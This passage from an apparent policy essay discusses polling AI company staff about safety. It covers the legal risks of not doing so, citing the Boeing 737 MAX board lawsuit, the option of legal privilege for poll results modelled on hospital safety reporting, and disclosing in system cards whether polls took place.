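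Not polling staff has legal risks too. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, partly because the board had no regular system for hearing about aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. An AI company's directors would be easier to defend if they had asked staff for their opinions and responded to them. But ordinary safety reports could also keep directors informed well enough to meet the legal standard, so fear of such a lawsuit won't by itself lead a company to poll its staff.

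Legislators could make polling less risky for companies by limiting the use of the results in lawsuits. In 2005, Congress made hospitals' safety reports to approved outside organisations privileged in most lawsuits, while leaving patients' medical records available. The same protection for polls would encourage companies to ask franker questions, but it would also deny the victims of an attack some of the best evidence that staff had warned the company.

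Without a new law, a company can make it easy to see when it avoids polling its staff. It can keep the core questions the same for a year, poll before every major release, and state in the system card whether the poll took place, how many people answered and whether the wording had changed. None of this reveals how anyone voted. A company that skipped a poll after running earlier ones would have to explain why.
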